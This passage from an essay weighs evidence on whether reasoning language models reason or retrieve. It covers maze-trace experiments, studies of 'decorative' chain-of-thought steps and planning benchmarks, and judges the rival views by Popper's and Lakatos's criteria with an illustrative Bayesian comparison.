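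The results are much weaker evidence for retrieval. The test mazes were random and new, and no path through them was in the training data. The swapped trace described a different maze, so it could not contain the path. The network must have computed the path internally, perhaps using the extra tokens as room to do so. This is closer to the hidden computation that Gekhman and Herzig found than to recall prompted by the trace, since the trace contained nothing relevant to recall.

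But the networks generalized poorly. The two that used traces solved about half to four-fifths of new mazes without loops and almost none with randomly placed walls, although the rules for moving were the same. Valmeekam and colleagues also report a test on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which would be the easiest problems for a program that had learned to search. The network trained on correct traces solved five, and in many cases it generated tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000.

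Another result suggests that networks may use correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell when they first added swapped traces and recovered only as nearly all the traces became swapped. If a network trained on correct traces ignored them, a few swapped ones should have done little harm. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A network may learn to use traces when they are reliable, ignore them when they never are, and have trouble when they are only sometimes right.

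### Steps with little effect on the answer

Experiments on full-sized models cannot check a trace against A*, but they can change a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this with eleven open models ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, using standard mathematics questions. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, cut the model off, asked for its final result and measured how likely it was to give its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score of a step is the average size of the two effects:

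score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

For example, suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 60% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 30% when they are not. The score is ½ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but it quickly got worse when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

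They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened examples. They report in the abstract that this cut its reasoning length by 66%, but their results show a drop from 732 tokens to 488, or one third. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%.

The study supports Kambhampati's warning that a convincing chain of thought may not show how a model found its answer, but not the stronger claim that the content of the text hardly matters, because the high-scoring steps mattered a great deal. In one example, a model that received corrupted earlier steps followed a later, correct checking step and recovered the right answer. Following a step's content so closely would be surprising if the tokens were only cues.

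Zhao and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal states that separates the steps a model uses from those it ignores. Adding the pattern could make a model use a step it had been ignoring, and subtracting it could make a model ignore a step it had been using. The pattern carried over from one set of questions to others. This suggests that models have some general way of taking a step into account, which would help them carry out a calculation but wouldn't be needed if they were only mumbling.

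A step with a low score may still have been useful when the model wrote it. A calculation that the model repeats elsewhere may survive a change to one copy, though changing the earlier steps as well partly guards against this. The test also changes only numbers, so it suits arithmetic better than steps that choose a strategy. People's rough work contains a lot of repetition too, and this does not mean that they did not reason.

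### Small models and easy questions

Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. This concern applies most strongly to *Beyond Semantics*. Its networks had never learned a human language, and the researchers chose their traces, whereas a reasoning model selects its own through training. The researchers got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, but it is still very small by 2026 standards. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens can work without carrying relevant meaning, and the experiment shows this.

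Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because of model size, since they include some of the largest open models, though larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. The questions were fairly easy for these models. A model that can answer almost at once needs few of its later steps, so the share of decorative steps might be lower on problems it can barely solve. Nobody has published the same test on research mathematics, where the length of the text is most likely to matter.

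The claim that the amount of text does not reflect difficulty has also held up less well with larger models. In the maze experiments, the number of tokens correlated with difficulty on familiar kinds of maze but not on unfamiliar kinds. But in Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the length of Gemini 3 Pro's text grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan.

Levy and colleagues' view that the tokens store the results of a computation fits much of this evidence. The network starts afresh for each token, so a computation continues from one round to the next through the text. On this view, an unfaithful chain of thought is compatible with real computation. The view does not explain the swapped traces well, though, because they had no connection to the maze the network was solving.

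### A compiled verifier or a learned procedure

The hardest question for Kambhampati's account is what "retrieval" means when a model works without a separate verifier. If the model solves new problems because training has built the checking into it, it is unclear how this differs from having learned a procedure for solving them.

Kambhampati's best answer is the inference horizon. Someone who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can apply it to thirty-digit numbers. A model with compiled guesses should do well on problems like those in its training but deteriorate beyond them. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are probably not learning the algorithm most of the time.

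The maze experiments support him. In one, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network only on mazes whose A* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those between 4,000 and 4,500. A constant error rate per token cannot easily explain this drop. With such a rate, and assuming the mazes in the training range averaged 2,250 tokens, the network should still have solved roughly half of the longest group. Its accuracy evidently depended on the trace lengths it was trained on.

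The best counterargument comes from problems whose rules are new to the model. A Blocksworld verifier compiled into a model during training doesn't help when the prompt describes the actions in random strings, unless the model can work out what the new rules allow and apply them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for most of the renamed competition problems. A skill that applies to whatever rules appear in the prompt is a procedure in the ordinary sense, even if the model learned it from examples and sometimes makes mistakes. People also learn procedures from examples and become less accurate on long problems.

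Kambhampati and colleagues cite a saying, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists in moving the "test" part of generate-test into the "generate" part. They say training does this to reasoning models. By that standard, compiling a verifier into a model would make it more intelligent, and "compiling reasoning into retrieval" would describe how a system learns to reason.

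The proponents better explain the maze networks, while their critics better explain Gemini's results on renamed planning problems. The two groups could test their explanations on one large model if a developer trained it on a public set of planning problems with a known maximum length and list of domains. Kambhampati's account predicts that accuracy would fall sharply just beyond that length and in domains with unfamiliar rules. If the model had learned a general procedure, accuracy should decline with length only as fast as its ordinary error rate implies, and new rules should make little difference.

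## Refinement or ad hoc rescue

People who hold the approximate retrieval view have explained the successes of reasoning models in five ways: a reasoning model is not an LLM, a verifier accounts for the success, developers trained the model on similar problems, the score came from search or the harness, and producing a right answer is not the same as reasoning. Each explanation could be true, but each also protects the view from a result that seemed to count against it. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over when such a change improves a theory and when it only shields the theory from refutation, and their criteria fit this case fairly well.

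### Why a failed prediction does not show what went wrong

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, nearby objects and much else. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

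The same entry gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the irregularity had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

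The approximate retrieval view has the same structure as Newton's theory in these examples. Its claim about mechanism predicts failure on a task only when combined with the premises about search, distance and supply. When a model succeeds, a proponent can therefore always drop one of these premises and keep the claim about mechanism without breaking any rule of logic. The dispute is about what the proponent offers in place of the dropped premise.

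### Popper and Lakatos

The best-known answer comes from Karl Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). Popper thought that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. He recalls describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to see the theory's ability to explain any case as its weakness. It could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one, so neither case was evidence for it.

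Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory after the fact, but thought that doing so lowers its scientific status. He wanted the people who hold a theory to agree in advance on which observations would refute it. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he lists four ways to escape refutation:

- adding an assumption,
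- changing a definition,
- doubting the experimenter, and
- doubting the competence of the theorist.

Popper did not ban every change that saves a theory from a failed test. He allowed an added assumption if the theory then rules out more than it did before. His example of an unacceptable assumption is FitzGerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which in his view only restored agreement with an experiment and had no testable consequences. He also allowed new definitions, provided that people treat the result as a new theory and test it again.

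The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard too strict for science as scientists practise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he instead judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" that the researchers refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of these turn out to be true. A fact is surprising only if rival programmes do not predict it. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail.

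Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers, he said, explained every failed prediction with assumptions "cooked up after the event". But he was also patient with theories that faced unresolved problems. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, and for nearly three centuries after Copernicus nobody could detect this. Astronomers kept Copernicus's theory anyway, and in 1838 they detected the shift with better telescopes. A programme can recover after a bad period, so any verdict on it is provisional.

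### Four questions

These criteria suggest four questions to ask about any change to a theory:

1. Did someone propose it before the result that it explains?
2. Does it predict anything that the earlier version and the rival view do not?
3. Has such a prediction come true?
4. Could a result that people are able to obtain count against it?

The first question matters least. Astronomers proposed an eighth planet only after Uranus had departed from its predicted orbit, and they were right. An early proposal still has an advantage, because nobody can have tailored it to the result. Vulcan is a useful comparison for the other three questions. The hypothesis turned out to be false, but it was testable, which makes it better than an untestable one.

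Here are short answers for the five responses. In this table, "shared" means that people who think models reason would make the same prediction.

| Response | Proposed before? | New prediction? | Come true? | Could a result count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasoning model is not an LLM | Partly | Yes, about base models | Yes | Yes |
| The verifier does the work | Yes for checking answers, only hinted at for training | Some, the main one shared | Partly | Yes, if proponents commit to details |
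| It was trained on similar problems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only with fresh tests or known training data |
| The score came from search or the harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, for part of the score | Yes, unless the search is secret |
| A right answer is not reasoning | Yes | Yes, in one form | Partly | Not in its general form |

### "A reasoning model is not an LLM"

Before any reasoning model existed, Kambhampati's group had written a footnote about step-by-step training that gave it some basis for this distinction. The group made the distinction explicit in September 2024, when it reported o1-preview's results and gave such models a new name.

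The narrower claim also predicted that base models would keep failing renamed planning problems however large they became. Anyone who expected scale to be enough would have predicted the opposite. GPT-4.1, released seven months later, still solved none of the renamed competition problems. This result supports the proponents, but their critics tend to overlook it. A single base model that solved most of the renamed problems would still be enough to refute the narrower claim.

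Under the narrower definition of "LLM", the claim no longer covers the strongest models. By Popper's rule, the group may redefine the term, but the result is a new and smaller theory, and evidence for the old one does not automatically carry over to statements about current models. The change causes problems when people forget it, as Debnath and colleagues did in October 2026 when they called language models in general poor planners.

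There is also a tension in the group's own position. In April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues asked whether reasoning models deserve a separate name. They pointed out that "large language model" has come to mean a network of a particular design that developers pretrain on text, tune to follow instructions and adjust to human preferences. Reasoning models have the same design and all of this training, and the group concluded that their additional training does not make them a different kind of model.

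They used this argument to suggest that R1 may still be retrieving. But if R1 counts as a language model here, it also counts as one for the claim that language models cannot plan, and it solved nearly all the plain Blocksworld problems. A proponent can avoid the contradiction by saying that R1 has the old mechanism and better material to retrieve. That is consistent, but it means that earlier models failed because of their training and that the mechanism never implied a limit on planning.

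### "The verifier does the work"

LLM-Modulo was published seven months before o1, so Kambhampati's group cannot have invented the verifier to explain away reasoning models. The proposal claimed both that a language model becomes useful when sound programs check its guesses and that it cannot plan without such programs.

The evidence has favored the positive half. Kambhampati and colleagues report that o1 also became more accurate when they used it as the guesser in such a system. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, which others built for other purposes, work in much the same way.

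The negative half has held up poorly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the validator checked each plan only after the model had finished, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved most of the problems, whether the names in them were ordinary or random.

Proponents of the approximate retrieval view reply that the verifier was used during training. The 2024 paper hinted at this when it suggested training on plans that had passed the critics, but the group developed the idea only after o1 and R1 had succeeded. The timing doesn't count against the idea if it is true, and for R1 much of it is. DeepSeek described the program that checked R1's answers during training, so the evidence for the idea doesn't rest only on R1's success.

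However, the reply contains two claims, that a checker shaped the model and that the result is retrieval. Nearly everyone accepts the first, including people who think R1 learned to reason, so it is not evidence for the second.

A better test of the second claim is the inference horizon, the length beyond which accuracy should drop sharply. This prediction rules out some results, so it passes the fourth question, and the group's small maze networks behaved as it predicts. But Kambhampati has not given a horizon for any large commercial model. If proponents locate the horizon only by seeing where a model fails, every result fits the claim. They could fix this by naming a length in advance.

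### Gains where answers can be checked

The compiled-verifier account also seems to predict that reasoning training will help most on tasks where a program can check the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that most of the documented advances are on tasks with formal verifiers. Kambhampati made a similar point about code and mathematics to Quanta Magazine in 2026.

Reasoning models probably have improved most on tasks with a checker, but this is weak support for the approximate retrieval view for two reasons. First, researchers can easily measure advances on these tasks, so documented advances would cluster there even if models had improved equally everywhere. Blocksworld, ARC and contest answers are popular tests largely because a program can score them. Second, Lakatos's point about rivals applies. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason, that training should also work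 best where the reward is accurate. Both sides expect the same pattern, so finding it favors neither.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite no experiment that compares gains with and without a checker. A good experiment would apply the same reinforcement training to a single base model and measure the improvement both on checkable tasks and on tasks such as legal advice or literary criticism, where the only judges are people who may disagree. Several results on mathematical proof partly substitute for such an experiment.

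There is no easy, reliable way to check a proof written in ordinary prose, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. In the spring of 2025 the prediction seemed to hold, because R1 did well on contest problems that ask only for an answer and very poorly on Olympiad proofs, though the Olympiad problems are also harder.

The claim looks weaker now, because within months models wrote gold-medal proofs in an area without a formal checker. A proponent can answer that developers found a substitute for the checker. This is true of at least one system, since NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models to judge proofs, and they were useful despite their mistakes.

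How well the prediction held up depends on what it meant. If gains require a sound formal verifier, the proof results count heavily against it. If they require only some signal that is right more often than wrong, the prediction survives but rules out very little, because every training method needs some kind of signal. The group's remarks about formal verifiers suggest the first meaning, but its description of learned verifiers allows the second.

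Having a checker is also not enough to produce gains. A program can prove that a small Blocksworld goal is impossible, yet o1-preview failed to identify most impossible goals. OpenAI may not have trained it on impossible problems. If so, gains depend on which tasks developers choose to train on, and the existence of a checker is only one influence on that choice.

The clearest evidence would come from subjects where even good graders disagree and nobody can settle who is right. If models trained only on mathematics and code also became much better at those subjects, the retrieval account would be hard to defend, because the verdicts compiled into the model would have nothing to do with the new task. Improvement in mathematics alone would instead cast doubt on the claim that such training teaches a general ability to reason.

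### "It was trained on similar problems"

Both Kambhampati and Chollet raised this possibility before reasoning models appeared, and it has led to several good predictions. If a model depends on having seen similar problems, its score should fall on new versions of a test. Some models' scores did fall on new school arithmetic problems, as did GPT-5.2's on ARC puzzles written in symbols.

But GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed only slightly worse in the renamed planning domains that it did not recognize. Training on similar problems explains some of the models' success, but this evidence suggests that it explains less than half.

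The response becomes ad hoc when a proponent uses it without any such test. Someone can say of any success that the training data must have contained something similar, just as Adler could explain any child's behavior. Popper's rule that a critic must answer a repeatable experiment with a counter-experiment applies here too. In *Falsifiability*, he also says that researchers may disregard a bare appeal to derivations that someone may discover in the future. A bare appeal to training data that may later be found deserves the same treatment.

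Companies keep their training data secret, so proponents can fairly say that the missing evidence is not their fault. That secrecy is a good reason to want more disclosure, but it isn't evidence that their suspicion is correct. ARC Prize had better support for its suspicion when it noticed Gemini using ARC's color code unprompted, a specific sign of training on ARC data.

Suspicion about one score is usually harmless. Popper allowed researchers to say that a single unrepeatable measurement was probably a mistake. But models from several companies have now succeeded on new planning problems, puzzles and proofs, and the same suspicion would have to be correct for nearly all of these results.

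### "The score came from search or the harness"

This response is the easiest to test, since anyone with access to a model can run it with and without the additional software. The idea also came early. In June 2024 Chollet expected the winning ARC system to combine a language model with program search, and Kambhampati had always asked who checks the answers.

Experiments such as Greenblatt's with GPT-4o and ARC Prize's with GPT-6 Astra have confirmed that the software matters. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both think the best systems work partly because conventional software guides and verifies their outputs. Kambhampati's examples are coding agents and AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that relies on Lean.

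The response does not explain the scores models get without the software. Without it, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and R1 solved far more renamed planning problems than any base model did. The response is therefore correct about a large part of many scores, but it fails as a general explanation.

It is also unclear which software should count against a model. Chollet's distinction between harnesses made for one benchmark and general settings is a reasonable answer, though he stated it after OpenAI complained about its score.

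Google has not said whether Gemini compares several attempts before it answers, and outsiders cannot test for hidden search. This somewhat weakens the case against Kambhampati, but choosing among attempts cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini must still produce a correct plan in at least one of them.

### "A right answer is not reasoning"

In one form, this is a good scientific claim. If a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut, it should fail when the shortcut stops working. Beger and colleagues found shortcut rules behind some of the models' correct answers to ARC-style puzzles. The related claim that a model's written steps need not be the ones it used to reach its answer has also held up. In April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues wondered whether it matters if the steps a model trains on are correct, and the group's later maze experiments suggested that it may not.

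Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine an example of why this matters only in some settings. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, and scientists use it because its predictions seem to work. But where nobody can check the answers, people need to know that the method behind them is sound.

No answer, however original, can refute the general claim that a right answer is not reasoning. That claim also changes what the view is about. In 2023 and 2024, Kambhampati's group scored plans by whether they worked and treated failures as evidence that models do not plan. By that standard, successes are evidence that they do. A proponent who wants to look past the answers has to say what would count as reasoning instead.

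One possible standard is Kambhampati's, that a reasoner can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. A proponent could test this by checking whether a model tends to accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones on new problems, or whether changing a step in its text changes the answer as logic requires. Zhao and colleagues did something like the second test, with mixed results. Without such a standard, the response only declines to use the word "reasoning".

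### An example with numbers

Probability gives a simple way to see what a proponent gains and loses by loosening a theory. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. A strict retrieval view gives a new model a 5% chance of solving most renamed planning problems, and the rival view, that models reason, gives it 60%. Bayes' rule says how a result should change the odds:

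new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on view A / chance of the result on view B).

If the model succeeds, the odds of the strict view against its rival fall from 1:1 to 1:12 (0.05:0.60). The strict view's probability drops from 50% to about 8%.

Now suppose the proponent loosens the view, perhaps by saying that the training data may or may not have included something similar, so that success has a 50% chance under it. The odds become 0.50:0.60, or 5:6, and the probability falls only to about 45%, so success is weak evidence against the loosened view.

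But if the loosened view gives success a 50% chance, it also gives failure a 50% chance. GPT-4's failure on the renamed problems had a 95% chance under the strict view and a 40% chance under the rival, so it favors the strict view over the rival by 2.4 to 1, but the loosened view by only 1.25 to 1. The proponent can't use the loosened view for the successes and the strict one for the failures. The first three rows of the table apply one probability of success to every model.

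| View | GPT-4 fails | Reasoning model succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict retrieval | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Loosened retrieval | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Models reason | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Retrieval, with a verifier compiled in training | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Training teaches models to reason | 90% | 60% | 54% |

After both results, the strict view is about one-fifth as likely as the view that models reason, while the loosened view is just as likely as the reasoning view. Together, the tests therefore give a believer in the loosened view no reason to become more or less confident in it.

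A proponent could fairly object that the revised view is not this loose. It predicts that base models will fail and that models trained with a checker will do better, as in the fourth row. This version explains both results much better than the three simple views do. The opposing view should also be judged in its best version, which is that base models mostly do not reason and that reinforcement training teaches them to. The last two rows are almost equal, and the small difference between them means nothing because it depends entirely on numbers I could have chosen differently.

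Each refined view also adds an assumption, which makes it less probable at the outset. Someone who adopts such a view only after seeing o1 should ask how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Both sides can cite statements from before o1. Kambhampati's group suggested training on verified plans in February 2024. That June, Patel told Chollet that his friends expected reinforcement learning on lines of reasoning to work fairly easily, and Chollet thought it would be the hard part. Patel's friends made the riskier forecast, and o1 came out three months later.

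### The same questions for the view that models reason

People who think that models reason have also had failures to explain, and some of their explanations are no better than the ones above.

The view that models were learning to reason has its best record on new predictions. It implied that later models would become able to solve renamed problems, puzzles with new rules and open mathematical questions, and they did. The strict retrieval view predicted none of this.

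OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness discarded its reasoning. That explanation was testable, and ARC Prize's two tests of Astra supported it. Lawsen attributed the failures in the Apple tests to output limits. That was testable too, but the models collapsed on puzzles well within those limits. Anyone with access to the models can check Bubeck's claim that the Apple results no longer apply from GPT-5.5 onward, because it names a version.

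Explanations other than retrieval can also fit any result. People in the field call a model's intelligence "jagged" when the model does well on hard tasks and badly on easy ones. The description is accurate, but it does not predict which easy tasks a model will fail. Attributing every success to reasoning and every failure to jaggedness therefore has the same problem as attributing every success to retrieval and every failure to poor retrieval.

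The claim also has a strong and a weak form. Bubeck made the strong claim when he said of the unit distance proof that the model reasons as a human would. Evidence that many written steps have little effect on a model's answer counts against this, though that evidence comes from other models. The weak claim, that models reason to some degree and unreliably, is much harder to refute. Its supporters should say how unreliable a model would have to be before they gave up the claim.

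Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine that researchers claim abilities for their models, expecting the claims to come true eventually. In 1976, Drew McDermott, who later brought disguised domains to the planning competition, similarly criticized programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it something like "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

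His advice applies to both sides, since people also used the name "retrieval" for a process before they had shown what it does. On the renamed problems, Gemini read rules it had not seen in that form and wrote a correct plan about two times in three. That description uses neither "retrieval" nor "reasoning". Supporters of the retrieval view have to explain why Gemini was right so often, while those who call the process reasoning have to account for the failures. Both sides could predict, before anyone runs the test, how the proportion of correct plans will change as the problems get longer.
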